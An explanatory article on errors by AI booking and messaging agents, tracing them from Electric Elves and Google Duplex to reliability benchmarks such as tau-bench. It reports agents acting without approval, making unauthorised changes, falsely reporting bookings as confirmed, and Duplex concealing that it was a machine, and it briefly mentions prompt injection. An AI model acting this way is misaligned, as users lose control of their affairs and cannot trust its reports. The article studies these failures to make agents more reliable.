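# When AI agents book or send the wrong thing: duplicate reservations, unintended messages and their correction

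## What an agent does when it books a room or sends a message

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by using websites, apps or other software for a person. If someone asks about hotels in Amsterdam, a chatbot writes an answer, while an agent can also compare the hotels, reserve a room and pay for it. People use agents to book flights and restaurant tables, to shop, and to write and send emails and texts. Agents sometimes book twice, buy something nobody ordered, write to the wrong person or report a booking that does not exist. When Meta launched its own agent, Vishal Shah, the company's vice president of AI products, told Reuters that nobody could rule out mistakes (Khaleej Times, *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps*, 2026).

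The issue grew in 2026 because millions of people began using such agents. Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September, and within a month and a half more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Internal data reported in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* showed that a little over 3 million people gave it at least one prompt a week in the first weeks. In December OpenAI opened Dots, its always-running agents, to everyone on the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan and, for the first time, to users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

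### The working loop

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, and agents that book hotels use the same basic loop. The program first puts together a prompt, a text containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model then produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, which is a single request to outside software, such as a hotel search. If the model asks for a tool call, the program makes the call, adds the reply to the end of the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. This continues, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model ends the turn with a message to the user, which may be an answer or a question.

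The model has no contact with the hotel except through this text. The agent's belief about a booking, loosely speaking, is whatever the prompt implies about it, so if a reply went missing or arrived garbled, the belief is wrong or incomplete. A model can also take in only so much text at once. When the conversation in a long task approaches a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, a step Bolin calls compaction. After that, what the agent knows about an early booking depends on how fully and accurately the shorter version records it.

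The agent's closing message may also be unreliable. In Bolin's example, Codex finishes by stating that it has added the file the user wanted. The loop does not check such a statement against the actual state of the files, or of the hotel's reservations, unless the model requests another tool call to do so.

Agents break a request into steps and, for convenience, often don't tell the user what those steps are, according to Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley. Meta now gives Muse's users a full list of what the agent has done and plans to do. OpenAI is adding a view to Dots where users can see running and finished tasks and stop those still running.

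### Web pages and programming interfaces

An agent can reach a hotel through a web page or a programming interface. On a web page, it reads text, clicks buttons and types into forms, roughly as a person does. Through a programming interface, it sends another program a request with named fields, such as check-in date and number of adults, and gets back a reply that also has named fields. AI companies package such interfaces as "connectors". Anthropic says its connectors let its model Claude retrieve a person's data and act in connected services, for example by sending messages in the workplace chat program Slack. Meta's agent Muse uses a company's connector where one exists and the company's website where none does, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026).

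An agent that books through a programming interface gets back an order number or an error code. An agent that books through a website gets a page designed for people and has to work out from it whether the booking went through. But developers cannot always choose the interface. According to Booking.com's *Accommodation tutorial*, a guide for software developers, an outside app may create bookings through the interface only with the company's approval, a sound business case and a partner agreement. Other apps have to send the traveller to Booking.com's website.

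### One hotel booking from start to finish

Tool calls that only fetch information are reads, and an agent can repeat them without harm. A write changes something in the world: it books, pays, sends, cancels or deletes. If an agent repeats a booking, it may reserve two rooms. Access controls for agents use the same distinction. Meta lets people decide whether its agent Muse can only read their email or can also send it (Meta, 2026). A separate system, Sentinel, then allows or blocks each action Muse proposes, or refers it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

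Booking.com's tutorial uses the example of a traveller who wants one room in Amsterdam for two adults from 6 to 8 November 2026. The company wrote it for people who build travel apps, but an agent that books through the interface has to make the same calls in the same order.

| Step | Read or write | What comes back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search by city, dates and number of guests | Read | A list of hotels, each with an identification number |
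| Look up a hotel's details | Read | Description, facilities, photographs |
| Ask for live availability at that hotel | Read | Rooms and current rates, with the cheapest suitable one as the recommendation |
| Preview the chosen room | Read | Final price, ways to pay, cancellation terms, and a token for the next step |
| Create the order, with guest details and payment | Write | An order number and a PIN |
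| Retrieve the order | Read | The reservation as it now stands |

The app starts by converting the traveller's words into codes. The search request takes a city's number instead of its name, so the app first has to look up Amsterdam's number, -2140479. The room is also identified by a string of digits. Every later call uses these codes, whether or not they match what the traveller meant.

The preview doesn't create a reservation, though it can look like a booking because it fixes the room, the dates, the guests and the price. Booking.com calls it "consultative" in a companion guide, *Create orders*. After the preview, the app gathers each guest's name and email address, the booker's postal address and telephone number, and the card details, and asks the traveller to confirm. Only the call that creates the order is a write. In the Amsterdam example, where the traveller pays at once, that call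 both takes the money and makes the reservation.

Before an agent submits a booking, it can easily correct a mistaken belief about the hotel by reading the data again. Prices and room availability change between calls, so Booking.com wants the traveller's final page to come from the latest preview rather than the earlier search. The preview's token also expires after 15 minutes. If an agent asks for approval and waits an hour for the answer, it must run the preview again, and the price may differ from the one the traveller just approved.

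After an agent tries to book a room, it may be wrong about whether the hotel has a reservation. If the call to create the order ends in a server error, the agent can't tell from the error whether the booking failed or whether it succeeded and only the reply was lost, which is called a lost acknowledgement. Giving up may leave the traveller with a room they don't know about, and trying again may book a second one. Booking.com advises developers to retry cautiously and in a way that cannot create duplicates. One way is to use an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request. In the same system, a repeated car hire order can return an error with the number of the existing reservation. The app should then look up that reservation and stop retrying.

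Even when a response arrives, it may not confirm the booking. When an app orders a car, the successful response has the status "Processing", which means that the company has accepted the request but not yet confirmed the car. Some hotel bookings work the same way. Emerging Travel Group's *Start booking process*, the documentation of a hotel wholesaler, describes a call that starts the booking, after which the caller has to check repeatedly for the result. An agent that stops checking too early will tell its user that the room is booked while the booking is still pending. Booking.com forbids its partners to display an order as confirmed at that stage, but the rule binds the app's developer and does not prevent a language model from writing that the order is confirmed.

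The information an agent stores about a booking can become outdated. Booking.com sells some rooms from other suppliers, and the number a guest gives at check-in for these rooms may change when the supplier updates its record. The company advises getting the number again two days before arrival. If the number had changed, an agent that stored it on the day of booking and never checked again would send its user to the front desk with the wrong one.

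The confirmation email comes last and does not pass through the loop, so the agent learns of it only if it has access to the inbox and checks there. In Expedia Group's *Lodging Booking API*, the email goes to an address that the caller includes in the booking request, so an agent that enters the wrong address can make a valid reservation without the traveller hearing about it. Like Booking.com, Expedia offers a separate call to view the booking afterwards. A read-back is a check like this, made after a write to see whether it took effect, and it is far better evidence than the agent's memory of having booked.

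Cancelling is a separate write. *The booking flow*, a guide from the smaller supplier Adrasis, splits it into two steps. The app first looks up the penalty, which is a read, and then cancels. A wrong booking is bearable mostly because of the cancellation window, the time during which the traveller can cancel free or for a known fee. The preview shows the window's terms before anyone pays.

### Sending a message

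Sending a message takes fewer steps than making a booking. The agent reads an address book or a list of chats to find the recipient, and may also read the earlier conversation. It then drafts the text, which changes nothing outside the agent. Sending the message is the only write. The recipient and the text can each be wrong independently of the other. There is no cancellation window after sending, and the recipient may read the message within seconds. A second message can apologise for the first but can't make the recipient forget it.

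Read-back helps less with a message than with a hotel booking. The sent mail folder will show that the message went out, to whom, and in what words. If the agent picked the wrong chat, the record will match what the agent believes it did but not what the user wanted. In the case that opens Bindley's story, an agent confused chat groups with similar names and posted its owner's bank balances to his company's Slack. The owner found out from an employee.

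### Four kinds of error

An action is duplicated when the agent makes a write more than once and the user wanted it exactly once, such as booking two rooms for the same night or sending a friend the same invitation twice. This can happen when the hotel's server gives an unclear reply and the agent repeats a booking that had already gone through. Each reservation may be correct on its own and match what the traveller asked for.

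An agent acts without being asked when the user neither requested nor approved the action, however sensible it may look. One user of an agent from the startup Instinct told Bindley of the Wall Street Journal that the agent had reserved a dinner table for an evening when she already had plans. Requests for suggestions need particular care because "find me a few options" and "get me one" can involve the same reads and differ only in the last call. Many agents ask for confirmation before that call, so the user can approve or refuse the write.

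In a wrong-target error, the user wanted a booking or a message, but the agent booked the wrong hotel, date or guest, or wrote to the wrong recipient. Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) repeats a law firm's example of an AI concierge that booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller flying to Naples, Italy. This error tends to arise early, when the agent turns words into codes, and every later step may look normal. In this example, the Florida hotel exists, its price is correct, and the confirmation is genuine.

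An agent misreports an action when its account does not match what happened. The most troublesome form is the false completion report, in which the agent states that a task succeeded although it failed or was done twice. Engadget mentions assistants that show a booking as "confirmed" while it is still pending. An agent may also report a failure when the booking succeeded but the acknowledgement was lost, and its user may well book the room again by hand, creating a duplicate reservation.

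Reading back the hotel's record is enough to reveal a duplicate booking or a false report. To catch a wrong target or an unrequested purchase, someone also has to compare that record with what the user wanted, which the hotel doesn't have on file.

In all four cases the agent is working for its user and nobody is interfering. Outside attacks and deliberate misuse are different problems. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email to get an agent to act against its user; Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* is a set of design rules against it. In deliberate misuse, the agent does what its user wants but the user's purpose is the problem, as when somebody has an agent fill a restaurant's evening with reservations that no one will keep. Those bookings can look the same as accidental ones in the restaurant's system. But unlike accidents such as a lost reply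 from a hotel's server, attacks and misuse involve people who will look for ways around a safeguard.

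## 2000–2022: Early assistants that rescheduled meetings and phoned restaurants

On 1 June 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute began using their own system, Electric Elves, around the clock. Its software assistants could change other people's plans. Each person in the group had an agent called Friday, which tracked its user's whereabouts through a calendar, computer activity and a GPS receiver attached to a handheld computer (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, *Electric Elves*, 2002). If the user was going to miss the start of a meeting, Friday could ask the user what to do and pass the answer to the other attendees' agents. It could also volunteer its user to give a talk, and it helped order lunch by fax.

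Electric Elves also booked restaurants for lunches at conferences. The system drew up a short list of well-reviewed places nearby, and an agent reserved a table through an online service only after the user had picked one. Even a minor change to a restaurant website's layout could break the programs that extracted its data. To catch such failures, the system compared new data with patterns from earlier, correct data, such as a street address usually starting with a number followed by a capitalised word.

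With meetings and talks, Friday could act without approval, and all the serious errors the researchers listed happened there.

### Learned rules and four bad decisions

The first version of Friday learned from its user's answers when to act alone. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes a two-week trial in which five people used it for their real meetings. When a user was running late, a dialogue box showed a proposed remedy, such as a five-minute delay, and a tick box let the user choose whether Friday should ask for confirmation in similar situations. A user who chose not to be asked gave Friday a kind of standing permission, approval given once for a whole class of actions. The researchers wanted this option because an agent that always asked would overwhelm people with trivial requests.

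A program called C4.5 turned the answers into two decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, such as how many people are attending and where the user is now. One tree predicted the remedy the user would choose, and the other predicted whether the user would want to be asked. One user's agent stopped making errors after ten meetings, and that user gave it full autonomy. Another user tended to choose a different remedy each time, so the agent kept guessing wrong and the user gave it no autonomy. These results rest on 20 decisions by the first user and 10 by the second, which are few examples for trees that used about a dozen facts about each meeting.

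In daily use, users who wanted to make a decision themselves were sometimes unavailable, and Friday waited indefinitely for them while their colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday did whatever the first decision tree predicted.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports four mistakes by the researchers' software agents. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because its decision tree had generalised too far from its examples. Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when a five-minute time limit ran out. Another agent delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's agent also volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give.

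Friday had asked Tambe about the presentation, but he didn't answer in time, so the agent followed a faulty rule. The time limit allowed the agent to act without an answer, even on decisions that the second tree had marked as the user's to make.

The repeated delays had a different cause, a rule that took no account of earlier delays or of the nuisance to everyone else. The agent applied the rule correctly each time, since its user was late and a short delay was the usual remedy. The delays totalled about four hours, which one longer postponement could have covered with a single announcement. Scerri and colleagues thought C4.5 might eventually have learned to avoid such mistakes, but only from a very large number of examples.

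### Acting now, asking, or buying time

In the second version, Friday compared courses of action by their expected value: the value of each possible outcome, multiplied by its probability and added up. Scerri and colleagues start from a simple formula for a decision made at time *t*:

EU(*t*) = EQ(*t*) − W(*t*)

EU is the expected value of the decision, EQ is its expected quality and W is the cost of having kept people waiting until then. Quality includes both the chance of a mistake and the harm it would do. Friday first estimates the quality of its own decision. It then estimates the quality of the user's, which is usually better, and the chance that the user will reply in time. Finally, it considers a cheap move that buys time, such as postponing the meeting a little. If Friday asks and is prepared to decide alone when no reply comes, the calculation is roughly this:

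expected value = (chance of a reply × value of the user's decision) + (chance of no reply × value of Friday's decision) − cost of waiting − cost of any delay

Suppose a meeting is about to start, the user is missing, and Friday has to decide whether to cancel. With invented point values, a right decision earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 40. Friday would be right 70% of the time, so deciding at once earns an average of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40, or 2 points. The example assumes, as Scerri and colleagues did, that a user who replies is always right, so a reply earns 20. Keeping colleagues waiting in the room for five minutes loses 6 points. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes loses 3, and everyone can go back to work in the meantime.

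People at their desks took an average of five minutes to answer, while people out with a handheld computer took an average of an hour. If a reply is equally likely at every moment, someone at a desk has a 63% chance of answering within five minutes and a 95% chance within 15 minutes. Someone out with a handheld has an 8% chance within five minutes and a 22% chance within 15.

| Course of action | User at a desk | User out with a handheld |
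| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide at once | 2 | 2 |
| Ask, wait five minutes, then decide alone | 7 | −3 |
| Postpone by 15 minutes, ask, then decide alone | 16 | 3 |

The 7 in the second row is 0.63 × 20 + 0.37 × 2 − 6, rounded. Asking is worthwhile when the user is at a desk. When the user is out, asking while colleagues wait is worse than deciding at once, because the reply will probably come too late. A short postponement is the best choice in both columns, though only by a small margin in the second.

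Delays helped less in the researchers' calculations. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding at once scored 14.8, asking first scored 41.9, and adding a delay raised that only to 42.05. With the user away from the department, the delay lowered the score from 31.4 to 28.0. Asking and then waiting without limit scored −277 even with the user in the office, which is consistent with the trouble the first version caused when it did this.

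Under the model, Friday should stop waiting and decide alone when the expected harm from waiting longer outweighs the benefit of getting the user's better decision. This point varies from meeting to meeting. A fixed five-minute limit that works well when the agent decides about as well as the user works badly when the user's decision would be ten times better.

Friday could adapt as events unfolded. For each meeting, it worked out in advance the best action in each of 2,800 situations, which differed in factors such as the time, the user's location and whether the user had replied. It did this with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning when the result of each step is uncertain. Chalupsky and colleagues describe one plan in which Friday asks the user, five minutes before the meeting, what to do. If Friday has no answer by the start time and the user hasn't arrived five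 minutes later, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes.

### The cost of changing an announced plan

Once the assistant Friday had told attendees that a meeting would start at three, changing the time carried what Scerri and colleagues call a team repair cost. This cost depends on how many people are attending, how long the delay is and how soon the meeting was due to begin. It is low for a chat between two colleagues and high for a full lecture at five o'clock on a Friday. A hotel's cancellation fee is a similar cost for today's agents.

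In the example above, the penalty for postponing the meeting was 3 points. If it were 15, the value of postponing while the user was at a desk would fall from 16 to about 4. Asking and waiting five minutes would still be worth 7, so Friday would ask rather than change the announced time.

The researchers also increased the penalty for each further delay and made it infinite for the fourth, which ruled that delay out. One long delay now scored better than several short ones, so an agent would no longer postpone a meeting 50 times. Wrongly cancelling a meeting also carried a large penalty, so Friday would ask before cancelling.

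As the researchers raised the team repair cost, the penalty for changing a plan, the number of situations in which Friday asked the user rose and then fell. When the penalty was low, a mistake did little harm and Friday could act alone. When it was very high, it was clear that Friday should leave the plan as it was. Friday needed the user's input most in between, where a change might or might not be worthwhile.

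Users could also overrule the calculation with fixed constraints. Some forbade Friday from moving meetings into the lunch hour. A user who always answered Friday's questions when at the office could forbid it from acting on its own if the user was there at meeting time. These constraints let people use what they knew about themselves without expressing it as probabilities and costs.

### Seven months of use

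Ten people used the Electric Elves agents heavily between June and December 2000. Scerri and colleagues count nearly 700 monitored meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays on their own. Chalupsky and colleagues count 1,128 monitored meetings, of which 285 were moved, 230 automatically and 55 by hand. The totals differ, but in both counts the agents changed many meetings without asking anyone.

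None of the four serious errors happened again after the researchers replaced the decision trees. The remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary. This is encouraging, but the researchers were testing the system on themselves, and they didn't run the two versions side by side, so it is hard to say how often the old errors would have recurred in the same months. Users had also begun to adapt to their agents. Some made sure to arrive a minute or two early in case their agent, Friday, classed them as late and postponed the meeting.

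In the group's later retrospective, *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) draw lessons about privacy, autonomy and the social norms of an office. People had felt uneasy about agents that posted their location on a web page all day. In *Beyond the Elves*, Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues (2008) acknowledge that the deployment of a related travel-monitoring system at DARPA, the US military's research agency, did not go exactly as planned either.

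### The people behind Google Duplex

Google Duplex phoned strangers, whereas Electric Elves mostly dealt with colleagues who had agents of their own. Google (2018) announced Duplex in May 2018 as a system that could complete specific tasks through natural telephone conversations. Google had trained its neural network on anonymised data from phone conversations. A phone call to a restaurant has no named fields for the date and number of guests, as a programming interface would, so Duplex had to establish these by talking. In one of Google's examples, the caller asks for "next Friday" and then has to explain which Friday that is.

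In a demonstration call quoted by Scientific American, Google's Duplex asked for an appointment at noon, but the receptionist had nothing until 1:15. Duplex then asked for a time between 10 and 12, and the receptionist found one at 10. The receptionists in the demonstrations evidently didn't know they were talking to a machine, and many people objected to the deception. Rishi Chandra, a Google vice president, promised that the company would be transparent with restaurants.

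Google released Duplex in four locations in November 2018 and expanded it to 43 US states in March 2019, according to *Google Duplex is Using Humans to Make Restaurant Reservations* (2019). New York Times reporters tested it in May for *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019). At one restaurant in Albany, California, a waiter took a call from "Google Assistant" and spoke to a man with an Irish accent, who said he wasn't a robot. Google later confirmed he worked in a call centre.

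Google told the newspaper that a person placed about 25% of Duplex calls, and that a person stepped in on about 15% of the calls the automated system began. Out of 100 calls, people would place 25 and join about 11 of the other 75, so about 36 would involve a person. Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019) gives the 15% without specifying that it applies only to automated calls, which makes the total look like 40.

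The share of bookings made by people was higher in the newspaper's own test. The reporters tried Duplex more than a dozen times and got four reservations, three of which people had made. Four bookings in one small city, two of them at the same restaurant, are too few to contradict Google's figures. The one fully automated call went well. The manager asked several times for the date and the size of the party, and Duplex repeated them. When he asked whether there would be children, it said it was booking for a client and wasn't sure. This was better than guessing, which might have put wrong details on the reservation.

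Google had people make some calls, partly as a precaution. A person might call if Google was unsure whether a restaurant took bookings, or if it suspected the user was a spammer. Android Authority's *Google Duplex callers are sometimes actually humans* (2019) lists some of the automatic checks: whether the name on the reservation looked like a prank, whether the phone number was foreign, and whether the restaurant was in a hotel. These checks didn't adapt quickly. A person phoned the same Tibetan restaurant on two consecutive days, although the first call had shown that it accepted reservations.

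Nobody outside Google could judge Duplex, its automated caller, by the number of tables booked, because call-centre staff made some of the bookings. Even reporters needed Google to tell them whether a person or the machine had called. The share of calls involving people doesn't measure the machine's errors either, because people placed a quarter of the calls from the start, and Duplex might have handled some of those without help. Neither figure shows how often Duplex alone would have booked the wrong evening or reported a table that didn't exist.

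When Friday, the Electric Elves agent, was unsure, it interrupted the person whose meeting was at stake. Duplex could instead hand a call to a paid Google worker without interrupting its user. The worker could clear up a misheard time, but was no more likely than Duplex to know that the user had asked for the wrong day. Nick Fox, the executive in charge of Google's assistant, told The New York Times that the company was in no hurry to remove people from the calls, because doing so could make the experience worse for restaurants.

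### When an assistant should ask

Designers by 2022 could draw on research that weighed the burden of asking the user a question against the harm of making a mistake. An early example was LookOut, a calendar assistant that Eric Horvitz described in 1999. It estimated the probability that the user wanted a particular action, then acted if the probability was high, did nothing if it was low, and asked the user if it was in between. Other researchers had simpler rules, such as handing control to the user whenever the agent was uncertain or whenever an error could do serious harm.

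LookOut's rule works if the user is at the screen and replies promptly. Electric Elves had shown what can happen otherwise, so Scerri and colleagues also accounted for the chance that the user would not reply and the harm caused by delay. Their method needs more information, because someone has to estimate how often the agent is right, how quickly people reply and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The researchers could do this for meetings in their own office, where the same few people met every week. Designers of a general assistant, which might book a hotel one day and write to a landlord the next, have much less information on which to base these estimates.

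In *RIAACT*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) questioned the earlier assumption that a user who replies is right. In their simulations of disaster response, human advice sometimes made a team of agents perform worse. The person might understand the overall situation but lack accurate, timely information about what each agent was facing. They concluded that agents should neither accept nor reject human input blindly. A traveller asked to approve a hotel booking is in a similar position if the request shows the price but not the town.

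## 2023–2024: Language-model agents and the first measurements of consistency

Developers had to prepare earlier assistants for each new kind of task, such as postponing a meeting (Friday) or asking for a table (Duplex). In 2023 AI companies began training language models to make tool calls, usually called function calling. A developer describes a tool in a few lines, including the fields it needs, and the model infers from an ordinary conversation when to use the tool and how to fill in the fields.

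This flexibility made agents less predictable. A decision tree gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, but a language model chooses at random among likely next words, so its answer can vary. A small change in a customer's phrasing can also lead to a different tool call. Developers can turn off the random choice, but some variation remains. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, attribute it to causes such as rounding in the hardware and the number of other requests a server is handling.

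One successful attempt shows that an agent can do a task, but gives little indication of how often it will succeed. An agent that fails half the time has an even chance of succeeding in a single demonstration, but someone who has it make bookings every day will soon see it fail.

### A simulated airline and a simulated shop

In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, tested this with an imaginary airline and online shop. The airline has 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks. The airline agent has six tools that change records, for actions such as booking and cancelling, and seven that don't.

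A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never sees, so the agent has to find out what the customer wants through conversation. In one example, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and "very brief".

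The agent also gets a written policy. Airline customers can't change a basic economy flight, for example, so the agent should refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook. The software enforces some of the rules, such as rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply others, such as working out how many bags a customer must pay for, which varies with membership status and cabin. The booking tool accepts any number the agent enters.

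When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct final state. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed, such as the amount saved. The agent can use any wording and look up any information. A duplicate booking, a wrong date or an unrequested cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state, so the agent fails.

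This grading works only if each task has a single right outcome, so the researchers rewrote the briefs until they could find no ambiguity. It can also miss an error that matters for delegated bookings, because an agent that makes the right return without asking can still pass even when the policy requires the customer's explicit agreement first.

### The chance of succeeding every time

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of two successes in a row is *p* × *p*, and the chance of *k* successes in a row is *p* to the power *k*. With 90% success per try, the chance of eight in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Yao and colleagues call their measure pass^k. It is this chance, worked out for each task and then averaged over all the tasks:

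pass^k = average over tasks of *p*ᵏ

Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. That suits code, because a programmer can test several versions and keep the one that works. It suits bookings poorly, because a traveller can't have an agent reserve eight hotels just to keep the correct one.

Researchers don't know *p* and have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded:

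estimated pass^k for one task = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. If four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%.

Agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores, because tasks differ in difficulty. All three agents below succeed 90% of the time on average over ten tasks.

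| Success per try | Average | pass^8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on five tasks, 80% on five | 90% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks, 0% on one | 90% | 90% |

The last agent's failures are the easiest to work around because its user can learn which task not to give it, whereas the first agent may fail at any task on any day.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested, succeeded on 61% of retail tries. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8, the chance of getting the same task right eight times out of eight, would have been about 2%. The measured figure was just under 25%, so the model must have done some tasks correctly almost every time and others rarely. Someone who delegates eight different tasks picked at random from the set has only about a 2% chance that all of them go right, because any of the eight may be a hard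 one.

Two agents entered in CAR-bench, another test of consistency, show the same effect in real results. *Policy as Code* (2026), which describes the winning entry, reports that each agent succeeded in 57 of 90 runs. The winner did 60% of the tasks correctly in all three tries, compared with 50% for the runner-up. The runner-up solved more tasks at least once, 77% against 67%, so it would have scored higher if the best of three tries had counted.

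### Scores in 2024 and in 2026

On the airline tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 35% of the time in 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus almost as often, and the older GPT-3.5 11% of the time. When Yao and colleagues removed the written policy, GPT-4o's score fell by 22 points on the airline tasks but by only four on the retail tasks. It had apparently handled most retail tasks by common sense.

The researchers also read 36 retail runs in which GPT-4o was at fault for the failure. In 55% of them, it put a wrong value in a tool call or gave the customer wrong information. In one, it offered the wrong lamp to a customer who wanted a less bright one, preferably with a mains adapter, and the customer approved it without checking its features. In another 25%, the agent took the wrong kind of action. For example, the shop's policy allows only one exchange per order, so an agent that exchanged one item straight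 away could not exchange the second. In the remaining 19%, it did only part of what the customer asked, such as correcting the address on one order and leaving the rest.

A later audit found mistakes in 24 of the test's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so the early airline scores understate what the agents could do. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's instructions had included examples from the test, according to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*.

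Sierra has extended the test twice. *τ²-Bench* (2025) added tasks at a telephone company whose customers have tools of their own, so the agent has to guide them as well as act. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 74% of retail tasks and 56% of airline tasks, but only 34% of the telephone tasks. Scores on the telephone tasks are now close to the maximum. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a collection of scores, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%.

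The airline tasks have proved harder. OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests on to many models, runs these tasks regularly to compare the providers that host the models. On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 had the highest score in OpenRouter's table, 80.0%, according to its *τ²-Bench*. The company chose the test to find differences between providers, so the table is a poor guide to how the newest models would do.

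In March 2026 the second extension added a bank, where agents must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded on about 25% of these tasks, and on 40% when the researchers gave it the right documents, according to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*. The company also began testing agents that talk to customers over noisy phone lines, where one misheard letter in a name can stop the agent from finding the account. The top score for a voice agent rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, Sierra reports. Researchers add harder tasks each time agents master a set, so a score near 100% on telephone support is weak evidence of how an agent will handle a bank's rules.

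### Missing details and unrequested changes

The briefs in τ-bench contain everything needed to reach one right answer, but real requests often leave out details. ToolEmu (2023) tested agents on instructions that omitted details a careful assistant would want to know before acting, and the researchers looked for harm when the agent filled the gaps by itself. A second language model imitated the tools the agent called, so no real bank account or mailbox was at risk, though an imitated bank may not respond as a real one would. Newer tests suggest that the problem has lasted. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents seldom ask for clarification when a request leaves its limits unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents that manage software systems and found that a vaguely worded aim did little harm if only one target was possible. Most actions on the wrong target came from instructions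 that didn't specify the target clearly.

AppWorld (2024) checks whether an agent changed anything it wasn't asked to change. It simulates nine everyday apps, including versions of Amazon, Gmail and the payment app Venmo, with about 100 fictitious users who have relatives and roommates. *Position* (2026), which uses AppWorld for its own experiments, describes 750 tasks that agents work through using 457 programming interfaces. If an agent paid a roommate correctly but also deleted an email it wasn't asked to delete, AppWorld would count the task as a failure, while a test that checked only the payment would count it as a success.

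How often agents make changes they shouldn't depends heavily on the task. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) counted writes in business tasks that only required looking something up, and found them in 9 of 465 tasks for one type of agent and 2 of 466 for another. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) used 201 office tasks, some with built-in traps, and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate was highest for ambiguous tasks, but it was still 8.4% for traps where the instructions were clear. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also included a change the agent shouldn't have made, which a user who checked only that the requested booking existed would have missed.

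### Whether reliability has kept up

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 airline tasks without known errors and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web and handling files. They ran the tasks repeatedly, reworded the requests, deliberately made some tool calls fail and asked each agent how confident it was. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but the study's overall reliability score rose only moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA.

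The agents handled failed tool calls well, though this part of the study measured whether they finished tasks, not whether they repeated bookings after a timeout. Many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they got no better at telling which answers were wrong. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

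The researchers wanted a measure of reliability that doesn't simply repeat accuracy, so they scored consistency of outcomes as the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time, so an agent that always failed at everything would get a perfect score. This measure is useful to an engineer looking for the cause of a fault, but a traveller wants to know how likely the agent is to get the booking right every time.

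The traveller's figure, the chance of succeeding twice at the same task, can be calculated from the published scores. If *p* is the chance of success on a task, the consistency score is the average of 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) over all tasks, and the chance of succeeding twice is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*). The traveller's figure is therefore the accuracy minus a quarter of the difference between 1 and the consistency score. The first two rows below come from Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

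| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on one try | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Two successes in a row (calculated) | about 55% | about 75% |

Consistency barely changed, but the chance of two correct results in a row rose about as much as accuracy did. These numbers are rough, since there were only 26 tasks and a few runs of each, but they suggest that "reliability lags behind capability" is true of the researchers' score and less true of what a customer would notice.

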